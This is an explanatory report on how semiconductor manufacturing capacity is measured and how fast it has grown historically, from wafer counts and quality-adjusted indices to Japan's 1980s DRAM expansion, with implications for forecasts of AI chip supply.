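# How fast semiconductor manufacturing capacity has grown: the record expansions and what they imply for AI scenarios

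## What chip capacity is and how its growth is measured

Semiconductor manufacturing capacity is the number of silicon wafers that chip factories can process in a given period. World capacity has grown by single-digit percentages in most recent years, but particular countries, companies and products have expanded much faster for a time. Japanese firms did so in computer memory in the early 1980s, and South Korean firms followed. Since 2023, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, has been expanding its output of AI processors. These expansions are relevant to AI forecasts, many of which assume that the supply of AI processors will multiply within a few years. Comparing the expansions with each other or with forecasts requires a common unit, but "capacity" is commonly used for several quantities that grow at very different speeds.

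### From wafer to chip

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300mm across in the newest factories, and a fab is a factory that builds circuits on wafers. This work is the front end of manufacturing. According to *The semiconductor*, a guide by the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, it takes hundreds of precisely controlled steps, which create millions of transistors and connect them through several layers of metal. One wafer carries hundreds or thousands of chips. In the back end, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, manufacturers saw the wafer into individual chips (each one a "die"), assemble each die into a package and test the result. The yield is the share of chips that work.

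During the front end, a wafer passes through the same kinds of machine repeatedly, because each layer needs its own round of depositing, patterning and etching. A fab with a fixed set of machines will therefore finish fewer wafers a month if each wafer needs more passes. This matters when a fab changes to a newer process.

The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month (wpm). OECD's *The chip landscape*, which presents the organisation's database of the world's fabs, defines capacity as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of chip type, yield or die size. Wafers are a better unit than chips because the same area of silicon might hold sixty large processors or several thousand small controllers. A count of chips could therefore jump when a fab changed customers, even if it had installed no new equipment.

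Wafers come in different diameters, and larger ones hold more chips. Analysts therefore convert them by area, most often to the equivalent of a 200mm (8-inch) wafer. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so one 300mm wafer counts as (300 ÷ 200)² = 2.25. For example, Knometa Research projected that new capacity in 2025 would come to 23.1 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a year, or 10.3 million 300mm-equivalents, according to the trade news site Evertiq. Confusing the two units would produce an error of more than a factor of two. The period matters too, since 23.1 million wafers a year is only about 1.9 million a month. The industry association SEMI put world capacity in 2023 at 29.6 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a month and expected it to grow by 6.4% the following year (SEMI, 2024).

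The growth rate also depends on which wafer sizes are counted. TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* covers only 300mm fabs and projected a second consecutive year of double-digit growth. That implies double-digit growth in 300mm capacity in 2024, whereas SEMI forecast 6.4% growth that year across all wafer sizes. TechInsights and SEMI count capacity separately, so the gap is not exact, but 300mm capacity should grow faster than the total while most new fabs use 300mm wafers and older lines are not expanding.

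These figures are estimates. The OECD builds its database on commercial data from SEMI and TechInsights, and it describes much of that data as educated guesses, for which confidence intervals would mean little. Figures for particular nodes (generations of manufacturing process, such as "5nm") are even less reliable. SEMI lists one feature size per fab, often the finest that the fab can make, which tends to overstate capacity at the newest nodes. When the OECD compared sources for Samsung's foundry business, Samsung's website listed eleven logic nodes and SEMI's dataset listed five. The data probably understate capacity in China. Of the 1,433 fabs in the database, 107 were only planned or under construction, and even projects with a high stated likelihood of opening can be put on hold, as Intel's in Magdeburg was.

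### Output as a product of four factors

Capacity is a maximum. What reaches customers depends on three further quantities:

Output = installed capacity × utilisation × good chips per wafer × performance per chip

For memory, bits per chip take the place of performance. Utilisation is the share of installed capacity in use, so capacity multiplied by utilisation gives actual wafer starts. For example, according to industry statistics reported by Semiconductor Digest (2006), world capacity in the second quarter of 2006 was about 1.744 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a week and actual starts were about 1.591 million, a utilisation of 91.2%. Over the previous year, capacity had grown by about 14%, while wafer starts had grown by 16.8% because existing lines were used more fully.

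Wafer starts fluctuate much more than capacity does. In the five years that I-Connect007's *Wafer Capacity Forecast to Climb 8.7% as 10 New Fabs Enter Production* reviews, yearly growth in starts ranged from −4.7% in 2019 to 19.0% in 2021, when utilisation rose sharply, while capacity growth stayed between 4.0% and 8.5%. Using growth in starts to measure expansion in 2021 would therefore give more than double the true rate. As a fab approaches its full theoretical rate, queues build up in front of busy machines and each wafer takes longer to finish, so fab managers trade speed against volume.

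To see how the factors combine, suppose a company makes only AI processors and each of the four quantities improves in a single year.

| Factor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity (wpm) | 100,000 | 108,000 | 1.08 |
| Utilisation | 85% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Good chips per wafer | 60 | 63 | 1.05 |
| Performance per chip (year 1 = 1) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Computing output per month | 5.10 million | 7.35 million | 1.44 |

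Capacity has grown by 8% and computing output by 44%. Both numbers are correct, and a headline could use either.

The company could not keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so raising it from 90% can add at most another 11% to output, and only once. The number of good chips per wafer stops rising once every chip works, unless the chips become smaller. Installed capacity and performance per chip can compound for many years, and if they alone continued to grow at the rates in the table, output would grow by about 30% a year instead of 44%. However, a designer can raise performance per chip by making the chip larger, which leaves room for fewer chips on the wafer, so performance per wafer is the safer quantity to track.

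Between 2000 and 2019, about 86% of the growth in the number of integrated circuits shipped came from additional wafer starts and 14% from more good chips per wafer, according to the market research firm IC Insights (*Record Amount of IC Capacity Forecast to be Added in 2021*, 2019). Shipments grew by an average of 6.5% a year, while the number of good chips per wafer rose by only 0.9% a year. Compounded over nineteen years, those rates mean roughly 3.3 times as many chips from 2.8 times as many wafers.

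The IC Insights split is based on unit counts, so a cheap controller and an AI processor count equally, regardless of performance. Manufacturers have mostly used smaller transistors to put more of them into each chip, and only to a small extent to fit more chips on each wafer. The split is good evidence that the industry needs more wafers to ship more chips, but it doesn't show that computing power has grown mainly through wafers. Over long periods it plainly has not. The Federal Reserve's quality-adjusted index of US semiconductor capacity, in FRED's *Industrial Capacity* (2015), rose more than a thousandfold between early 1972 and 2007.

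Recent gains from a change of node are more modest. Micron, the American memory maker, claims in *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM* that its 1γ process yields over 30% more bits per wafer than its predecessor. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* that the A14 node would have close to 20% higher chip density than N2 and run 10 to 15% faster at the same power. N2 entered volume production in late 2025 and A14 should follow in 2028, so density alone contributes less than 10% a year. Improvements in chip design add to that.

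### Growth rates and doubling times

Expansions last for different numbers of years, so comparing them requires a yearly rate. The compound annual growth rate is the constant rate that would turn the initial value into the final one over *n* years:

Growth rate = (final value ÷ initial value)^(1/*n*) − 1

A fab that goes from 40,000 to 100,000 wpm in four years has grown 2.5-fold, and the fourth root of 2.5 is 1.257, so its rate is 25.7% a year. (Dividing the total growth of 150% by four would give 37.5%, which is wrong.) For a constant yearly rate *g*, written as a decimal, the time to double is:

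Doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

| Growth per year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.26× | 1.47× | 9.0 years |
| 15% | 1.52× | 2.01× | 5.0 years |
| 25% | 1.95× | 3.05× | 3.1 years |
| 65% | 4.49× | 12.2× | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 8× | 32× | 1 year |

The last column assumes that the growth rate holds, which is usually doubtful. Growing 65% a year for five years is harder than doing it once. Growth is also easier from a small base. A company can double a new product line of 2,000 wafers a month with one modest order of machines, whereas doubling world capacity would mean duplicating the whole existing industry.

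### Four routes to more of one product

Building a new fab is the slowest way to add capacity. TSMC's Wei said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that construction takes two to three years and the ramp to full output takes another one to two. A decision in 2026 to build a fab would therefore bring full production between 2029 and 2031.

Much of that wait disappears if the building already exists and has room for more tools. The scarce resource is then clean-room space, the dust-free floor where the machines stand. TSMC plans to wind down two old fabs that process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production. But an empty clean room provides no capacity. TSMC had finished the structure of its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

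Converting a fab to a newer node can raise its output while lowering its wafer capacity, because newer processes generally need more steps. AnandTech's *Micron's DRAM Update* explains that multi-patterning, a memory-manufacturing technique that prints one layer in several passes, requires more lithography tools and clean-room space just to keep wafer starts from falling. In Insider Monkey's *Micron Technology, Inc. (NASDAQ:MU) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, Micron's management said that moving equipment from older nodes to the newest ones, without the capital spending that would once have accompanied the move, had brought a "structural reduction" in wafer capacity. If a conversion cut a fab's wafer starts by 10% but raised bits per wafer by 30%, its bit output would still rise by 17%.

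Memory companies have at times relied on conversion alone to increase output. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Oligopoly Woes* reports that Micron's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, attributed all of the company's bit growth to node transitions and expected no additional wafers for DRAM, computers' main working memory, or NAND, the flash memory used for storage. But in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*, Micron's Manish Bhatia later said that new wafer capacity was needed to meet long-term demand for DRAM, though it had not been needed for NAND until then.

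Reallocation moves existing capacity from one product to another. If a company with 100,000 wpm raises the share it gives to AI processors from 10% to 20% in a year, its output of AI processors doubles but its capacity does not change. Its other products lose 11% of their wafers. Reallocation can be quick, but the share can only rise until the other products run out or their buyers pay enough to keep the remaining wafers. Total output may also fall. Micron noted in 2023 that the die for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, was twice as big as an ordinary DRAM die with the same number of bits, so each wafer moved to high-bandwidth memory yields fewer bits.

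Companies combine the routes, and their announcements do not always separate them. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that TSMC will build a new fab, with production to start in the first half of 2028, and convert some of its 5nm capacity to 3nm. Both add 3nm capacity, but the conversion removes 5nm capacity, so only the new fab counts as growth in TSMC's total capacity at 5nm and below.

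### Why revenue and spending are poor proxies

Companies publish revenue and capital expenditure (capex) every quarter but seldom publish wafer counts. Revenue is an unreliable substitute for wafer counts because it also depends on price, and prices rise when capacity is short. According to IC Insights, high utilisation in the years before 2019 pushed up average chip prices, especially in memory. New fabs then opened during a downturn, utilisation fell from 94% in 2018 to 86% in 2019, and memory prices dropped sharply, so revenue would have shown a contraction even though capacity had grown.

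Revenue can also grow because a company sells a more expensive mix of wafers. TSMC expects its dollar revenue to grow by slightly more than 40% in 2026. The 3nm node's share of its wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of that year to 30% in the second, and a 3nm wafer sells for far more than an older one. Some of the 40% growth comes from additional wafers, but it is impossible to tell how much from revenue alone.

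Capital spending is also a misleading measure of capacity growth, for different reasons. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) projects that equipment spending will grow 29% in 2026, to $159 billion, while installed capacity grows 5%. For 2027 it projects 14% and 6%. The gap is partly due to the years between ordering a fab and filling it, and partly to machines for newer nodes costing more per wafer. Some of the money also goes to things other than front-end capacity. TSMC assigns 10 to 20% of its 2026 budget of $60–64 billion to packaging, testing, mask making and similar items. Other spending only keeps capacity from shrinking. Micron is spending roughly $24 billion on a clean room for NAND in Singapore, and TechInsights' *Why Micron’s Singapore NAND Expansion Marks a New Phase of Capacity Planning* (2026) judges that the main purpose is to keep wafer output from falling as processes become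 more complex.

Spending can also fall much more than capacity does. The industry cut capital spending by 29% in 2008 and by a further 40% in 2009, which left it 57% below its 2007 level. Installed capacity fell by 6% in 2009, the largest decline on record.

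## The growth of world capacity since the 1970s

Since 2000, the number of wafers the world's fabs can process has grown by less than 10% in most years, and by about 16% in the fastest year in the available counts. Adjusted for chip performance, American capacity grew by roughly 50% a year for five years in the 1990s. A forecast that looks unprecedented when capacity is measured in wafers can therefore look ordinary when it is adjusted for performance.

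### Wafer capacity year by year

The yearly record of capacity in wafers combines several counts. During the 2000s an industry survey, the Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), reported installed capacity and wafer starts every quarter. Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (2008) gives its figures for 2004 to 2007. The survey ended with the fourth quarter of 2011, after two companies concluded that taking part was no longer of value to them, according to *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report*. Jewell's *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014) states that reliable world data had not been available since.

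IC Insights made its own yearly estimates, which Evertiq's *Wafer capacity to climb 8.7% as 10 new fabs enter production* tabulates for 2016 to 2022. Knometa Research, which took over this work from IC Insights, published estimates for a few earlier years in *Industry’s aggressive fab expansion plans do not necessarily mean a capacity glut* (2022). The trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor reported SEMI's figures for the years around 2000.

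| Year | Growth in world wafer capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 and 1998 | at least 4% a year | SEMI, in Silicon Semiconductor |
| 2001 | under 2% | SEMI, in Silicon Semiconductor |
| 2002 | below zero | IC Insights, in Evertiq |
| 2004 | 9.4% | SICAS, in Semiconductor Digest |
| 2005 | 11.5% | SICAS, in Semiconductor Digest |
| 2006 | 15.2% | SICAS, in Semiconductor Digest |
| 2007 | 12.4% | SICAS, in Semiconductor Digest |
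| 2008 | 10.4% | Knometa Research |
| 2009 | −6% | IC Insights, in Evertiq |
| 2011 | 8.0% | Knometa Research |
| 2016 | 4.0% | IC Insights, in Evertiq |
| 2017 | 6.5% | IC Insights, in Evertiq |
| 2018 | 5.8% | IC Insights, in Evertiq |
| 2019 | 4.1% | IC Insights, in Evertiq |
| 2020 | 6.5% | IC Insights, in Evertiq |
| 2021 | 8.5% | IC Insights, in Evertiq |
| 2022 (forecast) | 8.7% | IC Insights, in Evertiq |

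The SICAS growth rates are measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. Growth rates from different counts can be shown in one table even though the capacity levels behind them aren't comparable. IC Insights put capacity in 2021 at 242.5 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a year, or about 20 million a month, and SEMI put it at 29.6 million a month in 2023. Two years of growth cannot explain that gap. One likely reason for it is that IC Insights counts only integrated circuits.

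On the SICAS count, the fastest four quarters were those to the third quarter of 2007, when capacity grew by 15.7%. The fastest three years ran from the end of 2004 to the end of 2007. Capacity rose from 1.466 million to 2.118 million wafers a week, a rate of 13.0% a year. The fastest five years ended at the peak in the third quarter of 2008, with growth of about 11% a year. (The level at the peak is an inference from Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS 4Q10 data* (2011), according to which capacity in late 2010 was still almost 10% lower.)

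These records are tentative because SEMI's floor of 4% for 1997 and 1998 does not show how fast wafer capacity grew in 1995, 1996 and 2000, when investment peaked. Growth in those years may have matched or exceeded that of 2006.

Nearly all of the growth in 2007 came from fabs that use 300mm wafers. Their share of capacity rose from just under 30% to 37% during the year. That works out to roughly 225,000 more wafers a week, in 200mm equivalents, compared with a net gain of 234,000 for the whole industry.

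After 2010, growth became slower and steadier. IC Insights' *New IC Manufacturing Lines to Boost Total Industry Wafer Capacity 8%* (2018) puts every yearly change since 2010 between 2% and 8%, and the average for 2012–2017 at 4.8%. The average over the five years to 2021 was 6.3%. Annual additions have still reached record volumes because the base is so much larger. Growth of 8.5% in 2021 added capacity for 19 million wafers a year, more than a tenth of the industry's total capacity in 2016.

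Capacity forecasts have tended to be too high. In 2018 IC Insights expected capacity to grow 8% that year and 8% the next, but it grew 5.8% and 4.1%. In December 2019 IC Insights wrote that the industry could add as much as 17.9 million wafers of yearly capacity in 2020 and 20.8 million in 2021, but the industry added 13.7 million and 19.0 million. An earlier SEMI forecast was also too high. *Global chip making capacity rises, says SEMI* (Clarke, 2010) reported that SEMI expected growth of at least 9% in 2012, more than IC Insights later recorded for any year of that decade. Chipmakers announce fabs when prices are high and delay them when prices fall, as memory makers did in 2019. SEMI's projections of 5% growth in 2026 and 6% in 2027 also depend on companies carrying out their plans.

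### The investment booms of 1993–1996 and 2000

Chipmakers spent about $12 billion on plant and equipment in 1990, according to an estimate by the research firm Dataquest that Tech Monitor reported. IC Insights put the total for 1996 at $43.1 billion. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different firms, but it implies growth of about 24% a year.

*1998 capital spending trends* (McClean, 1998), by the president of IC Insights, traces the boom to the lean years before it. Sales of integrated circuits grew by 10% a year or less from 1989 to 1993, and many producers cut their investment. At the time, a fab took 18 to 24 months to build and start up, so the low spending did not cause a shortage until the middle of the decade. Companies responded by raising capital spending at double-digit rates in each year from 1993 to 1995, which the industry did not do again for three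 years in a row until 2020–2022 (IC Insights, 2022). By 1996 they were spending 32% of their sales on new plant, whereas McClean estimated that 21 to 22% was enough to keep up with demand.

Much of this capacity arrived after the shortage had ended. McClean dates the glut to January 1996. Average chip prices fell by 10% that year and by 15% in 1997, even though the number of chips sold rose by 22% in 1997, so the cause was excess supply rather than weak demand. Capital spending fell by 12% in 1997, and McClean forecast a further 23% fall in 1998, to $29.1 billion, with the deepest cuts in South Korea. Wafer capacity, on SEMI's count, still grew by at least 4% in both years. Semiconductor Digest's *IC Insights' McClean suggests '98 fab spending still high* reported in early 1998 that fabs begun during the boom were still opening. No company wanted to be the one that stopped investing, in what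 McClean called "a big game of chicken", because companies that invest through a downturn gain market share when demand returns.

The next boom was shorter and steeper. Capital spending rose by 84% in 2000, according to Lightwave's *Gartner Dataquest forecasts decline in worldwide semiconductor spending*, and later Dataquest figures imply a total of about $62 billion. TSMC increased its own budget by 167%, to $4.4 billion, and Design & Reuse reported that the company wanted to return to a planned capacity growth of 25% a year. Fabs were almost full, with world utilisation reaching 96.4% in the third quarter of 2000, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Fab utilization reaches four-year high in 2Q* (2004). Lunday reported at the time that McClean had warned that the market could not absorb another 50% rise in spending, and that a harsh downturn would follow in 2002 if spending kept rising.

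A year after the peak, world capacity utilisation was 64.2%. Wafer suppliers shipped 29% less silicon by area in 2001, according to Electronics Online's *Silicon industry revenues fell to $10.4 billion in 2001* (2002). Capital spending fell by 28.9%, according to Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002).

TSMC's figures for the third quarter of 2001 (reported in Burggraaf 2002) show how the delay between ordering and opening a fab made matters worse. The company shipped 53% fewer wafers than a year earlier, and its utilisation fell from 107% to 41%. (Foundries can exceed 100% because they rate their capacity below the physical limit.) If capacity had not changed, shipments would have fallen by 62%. The smaller drop implies that TSMC's capacity grew by more than a fifth over the year, while demand was falling.

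Other companies closed lines. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), TSMC's Taiwanese rival, was running at 36% of capacity and decided to cut its 200mm capacity by about a third by mid-2002. In 2002 the industry recorded its first net loss of wafer capacity, according to IC Insights. SEMI's figures put the low point in 2001, possibly because SEMI dates closures differently.

So the largest one-year rise in spending preceded the weakest wafer growth the industry had yet seen. Cancelled orders explain part of this, and so does a change in what companies bought. Klaus Rinnen of Gartner Dataquest observed that chipmakers had begun in 2000 to shift their orders from tools that add capacity to tools for newer technology. TSMC had planned to invest $3.6 billion in 2001 but invested $2.2 billion, and committed more than half of that to 300mm fabs.

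The contraction of 2009 was deeper. Companies cut investment for two years and closed many lines that used wafers of 200mm or less. The 6% decline reported by IC Insights compares whole years. Quarterly figures from SICAS show a larger fall of about 14% from the peak in the third quarter of 2008 to the low in early 2010. By the end of 2010, capacity had recovered only to its level of two years before.

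Investment used to recover quickly from such episodes. Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor Capital Spending Rebound Fails to Materialize in 2015* (2016) lists six periods since 1983 in which capital spending fell by 10% or more. After each of the first five, spending jumped by 45% or more within two years. After the sixth, in 2012–2013, it fell by 1% in 2015 and grew by 4% in 2016. IC Insights took the weaker swings as a sign of a maturing industry. Spending later jumped again, by 35% in 2021, but wafer capacity grew by only 8.5% that year.

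### Capacity adjusted for performance

Wafer counts from before the late 1990s are scarce, but the US Federal Reserve's index of semiconductor capacity goes back to 1972. The index measures capacity by the price-adjusted value of American chip output rather than by wafers. Corrado's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* describes the method the Fed adopted. Fed staff estimate the value of output from detailed counts and prices of individual products, then divide it by a matched-model price index, which tracks the price of the same chip from one period to the next. They divide the resulting output by the utilisation rate to get capacity.

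Suppose a factory sells a million processors at $100 each. The next year it sells a million units of a new model, also at $100, while the price of the old model has fallen to $60. Revenue and the number of chips sold are unchanged, but the price index has fallen by 40%, so measured output has risen by 67% (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). The method counts each new chip as 1.67 old ones because buyers will pay 1.67 times as much for it. The index therefore measures quality by market price, which may differ from computing speed. For instance, if a shortage raised the price of only the newest chips, the increase would be counted as an improvement in quality.

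This index grew by an average of 22% a year between the end of 1972 and the end of 2014, according to FRED data. Growth averaged 16% a year until 1994, 51% a year over the seven years to 2001, and 19% a year after that. The fastest calendar year was 1998, when the index grew by 70%.

| | Fastest year | Fastest three years | Fastest five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wafer capacity (SICAS) | 15.7% (to Q3 2007) | 13.0% a year (Q4 2004–Q4 2007) | about 11% a year (Q3 2003–Q3 2008) |
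| US semiconductor capacity, quality-adjusted (Fed) | 70% (Q4 1997–Q4 1998) | 62% a year (Q4 1995–Q4 1998) | 54% a year (Q4 1994–Q4 1999) |

At 13.0% a year, capacity grows 1.44-fold in three years. At 62% it grows 4.2-fold.

The 1998 figure is uncertain because the Fed has revised these estimates heavily. An earlier Fed table, *Rates of Growth in Capacity, by Industry Groups, 1994-1998*, gives 33.4% for that year, less than half the later figure, and shows the fastest growth in 1995, at 58.7%. That table also covers other electronic components, but revisions alone could be large, since in the same table the Fed raised its estimate for 1996 by 24.8 percentage points. The two versions agree better over longer periods. For the five years from 1994 to 1998, the earlier one gives growth of 45% a year and the later one 53%. Growth of about 50% a year over those five years is therefore a more reliable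 summary of the 1990s than any single year's rate.

The Fed also publishes an index for semiconductors, computers and communications equipment combined. In the earlier table, the combined capacity of these industries grew by 23.2% in 1994, 41.0% in 1995, 46.3% in 1996, 37.4% in 1997 and 34.8% in 1998, measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. Corrado's later revision gives average growth of 42.0% a year for 1996–2000, with single years between 37.8% and 48.0%.

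Nothing similar is happening now. In the third quarter of 2026 the group's capacity was 14.6% higher than a year before, according to FRED, and it had grown by 13.6% a year over the previous three years. Growth has slowed slightly since the start of 2026, when the yearly rate was close to 17%. It is still a marked recovery from the period between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, when the monthly series in FRED fell by about 1% even though the world's wafer capacity grew by almost 16%.

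The index covers only plants in the United States, while most of the recent growth in wafer capacity has been in Asia. An AI processor that an American company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan isn't counted in the index, so the 14.6% figure is a poor guide to the supply of AI chips.

### How both rates can be true

The figures for 1997 show how far measures of the same industry can diverge within one year.

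| Measure, 1997 | Change on previous year |
|---|---|
| Average chip price | −15% |
| World capital spending | −12% |
| World wafer capacity | at least +4% |
| Chips sold | +22% |
| US semiconductor capacity, quality-adjusted | +52% |
| DRAM bits used | +98% |

Technical progress explains most of the gap between the wafer figure and the last two. Chipmakers in the 1990s were moving quickly to finer processes, so each wafer came to hold much more memory or processing power. These sources give no wafer figures for American plants alone. But even on the generous assumption that American wafer capacity grew by 15% in 1998, as the world's did in 2006, quality per wafer would have had to rise by 48% to produce the Fed's 70%.

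For the same reason, quality-adjusted capacity can keep growing while wafer capacity shrinks. The Fed's semiconductor index rose by 17% in 2002 and by 30% in 2009, the two years when world wafer capacity fell.

An AI scenario should be compared with the measure that matches its unit. Many scenarios state the supply of AI computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would give the same performance. This unit adjusts for quality, so single-digit growth in wafers does not limit it. The closest industry-wide precedent is the Fed's index, which grew 62% a year over three years and 54% a year over five. A scenario that assumes a certain number of new fabs or wafers should be compared with the 13% growth rate of 2004–2007.

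However, the 1990s growth rates do not carry over directly to the 2020s. Even if wafer capacity grew by 13% a year, quality per wafer would have to rise by 43% a year to match 62% annual growth. That is far more than the density gain from TSMC's move to A14, which is under 10% a year.

AI processors also use only part of the world's capacity, and a part can grow much faster than the whole. Semiconductor Digest reported that capacity for processes finer than 120nm, then the leading edge, grew by 48.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2007, to 935,000 wafers a week. That was more than two-fifths of all capacity, so the growth did not depend on a small base. The increase of about 307,000 wafers a week was slightly more than the whole industry's net gain, so capacity at older processes shrank.

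## Japan's DRAM build-out, 1978–1986

Japanese factories raised their yearly output of memory chips 3.7-fold between 1982 and 1984. Four of the largest producers increased their investment in chip plants almost sixfold between 1980 and 1984, then cut it by 71% in two years. The expansion gave Japanese companies most of the world market for DRAM. American competitors called the expansion predatory. If they were right, it is a poor guide to how fast an industry can grow in response to ordinary demand.

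### From follower to market leader

American companies introduced the first widely used DRAM in 1970. It held 1,024 bits (1K), and each later generation held four times as many as the one before (4K, 16K, 64K, 256K). In 1980 Japanese companies had about 25% of the world market for all semiconductors, and American companies had more than half, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

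By then Japan had already begun to catch up in memory, as the economist Kenneth Flamm describes in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (1993). As Japan dismantled its import barriers in the 1970s, its telephone monopoly and its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) each launched a cooperative research programme to help chipmakers face foreign competition. The programmes concentrated on mass-producing computer chips, particularly DRAM. By the end of 1979, Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC held 40% of the American market for 16K chips. They brought out the 64K chip in mid-1981, before most of their American rivals. Japanese companies overtook American ones in that product the same year and had about 70% of 64K sales in the United States by spring 1982.

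Six companies made 94% of Japan's 64K chips in 1983, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *64K Dynamic Random Access Memory Components from Japan* (1986). They were Hitachi (25%), NEC (24%), Fujitsu (17%), Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba (11% each) and Oki (6%). All six were making the next generation, the 256K chip, in volume by 1984.

An early start mattered because yields improve with practice. Flamm cites an industry rule of thumb that the cost of a chip falls by 28% each time a producer's cumulative output doubles. By that rule, a company that has made eight times as many chips as a rival has 63% lower costs. Early producers also found it easier to sell chips, because computer makers spent between a few weeks and six months testing a supplier's chip before approving it, and a buyer with three or four approved suppliers often had no interest in another. Late entrants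 therefore sold fewer chips, so their costs fell more slowly.

The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan also says Japanese chips succeeded with American computer makers because of their quality, along with reliable delivery and price. The museum gives no defect rates or yields for either country, so it is hard to judge how much quality contributed compared with price.

The Japanese producers were large electronics groups that also sold computers, telephone equipment or household appliances, which helped them finance chip plants. According to company figures in Parsons' *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* (1999), NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba together invested ¥418 billion in chip plants in 1984. This was less than 7% of their combined sales but about 2.5 times their combined after-tax profit from all businesses. Profits alone could not have covered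 it, so the rest had to come from depreciation allowances or from outside finance, such as bonds and loans from the banks in each company's industrial group. The figures do not show how much each source contributed.

### Growth in investment, chips and bits

Official Japanese statistics did not separate DRAM from other memory chips, and they counted chips rather than bits or wafers. The build-out's growth therefore has to be estimated from several data series, none of which covers exactly Japanese DRAM.

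| Year | Chip investment, four firms (¥ billion) | Change in investment | Change in value of chips produced, four firms | Change in memory chips made in Japan | Change in DRAM bits bought in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 93 | – | – | – | – |
| 1981 | 127 | +37% | +20% | – | – |
| 1982 | 165 | +30% | +17% | – | – |
| 1983 | 309 | +87% | +40% | +138% | – |
| 1984 | 549 | +78% | +51% | +56% | +93% |
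| 1985 | 334 | −39% | −22% | – | +34% |
| 1986 | 160 | −52% | +2% | – | – |
| 1987 | 190 | +19% | +12% | – | – |

The four firms are NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu. The figures for their investment and production come from Parsons and include every kind of chip. The count of memory chips comes from the U.S. International Trade Commission and covers all metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) memory, and only about 31% of those chips were DRAM in 1983. The last column is calculated from the Commission's count of DRAM chips sold in the United States, wherever their makers were based. It treats all chips except 64K and 256K ones as 16K chips, which introduces only a small error.

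Investment by the four firms grew by 56% a year from 1980 to 1984. The consultancy Integrated Circuit Engineering estimated that Japanese chip investment doubled in 1984, from $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion, and then fell by about 19% in 1985, compared with 39% for the four firms. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different companies and accounting years.

The number of memory chips grew by 92% a year over the two years to 1984, from 311 million to 1.15 billion. The Commission inferred that capacity had increased significantly. But the number of chips probably grew faster than capacity, because yields on the 64K chip were probably still improving and the recovery in demand in 1983 allowed companies to use existing lines more fully.

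No yearly figures for Japanese wafer capacity are available for these years, and wafers were getting larger. Japanese companies planned to open 18 production lines for 6-inch wafers between the third quarter of 1984 and the end of 1986. A 6-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 4-inch one, so a company that switched could more than double its capacity by area without starting more wafers.

American sales figures show that customers bought 1.28 times as many DRAM chips in 1984 as in 1983, and the average chip held 1.51 times as many bits, so they bought 1.93 times as many bits in total. The increase in wafers needed depends on how many good chips each wafer yielded, which the Commission did not report. The table shows three possibilities, all for wafers of constant size.

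| Change in good chips per wafer | Wafers needed | Bits per wafer | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28× | 1.51× | 1.93× |
| +10% | 1.16× | 1.66× | 1.93× |
| +20% | 1.07× | 1.81× | 1.93× |

In all three cases, most of the growth came from putting more bits on each wafer. In 1985 this was the only source of growth, unless the number of good chips per wafer fell sharply. Customers bought 14% fewer chips that year, but the average chip held 56% more bits because the 256K chip was replacing the 64K. The total number of bits they bought therefore still rose 34%.

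The same method gives a rough estimate for Japan. If the number of DRAM chips Japan produced grew by 56% in 1984, as its output of all memory chips did, and bits per chip rose as much as they did in American sales, Japan's DRAM output measured in bits grew by about 135% that year. Both assumptions are uncertain, and most of the memory chips in the Japanese count were not DRAM.

### Market share and world supply

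The world production shares in Flamm, based on Dataquest's data, show whether Japanese companies' output grew more because the world market expanded or because they took a larger share of it.

| Japanese companies' share of world output | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAM | 73% | 66% | 60% | 58% | 61% | 67% | 57% |
| 256K DRAM | – | 100% | 93% | 92% | 85% | 82% | 66% |

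The Japanese share of 64K output fell during the fastest expansion, from 1982 to 1984. Japanese companies were adding capacity quickly, but so were their competitors. Plants in the United States produced 116% more 64K chips in 1984 than in 1983, while American companies' share of world output stayed at 38%. The first figure is based on where the chips were made and the second on which companies made them, but together they suggest that world output of 64K chips roughly doubled over that year and that Japanese output grew at about the same rate.

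Part of the American increase came from companies switching production from 16K chips to the denser product. Output of 16K chips in American plants fell by 64% in 1984, and the companies' total output of DRAM chips rose by only 7%.

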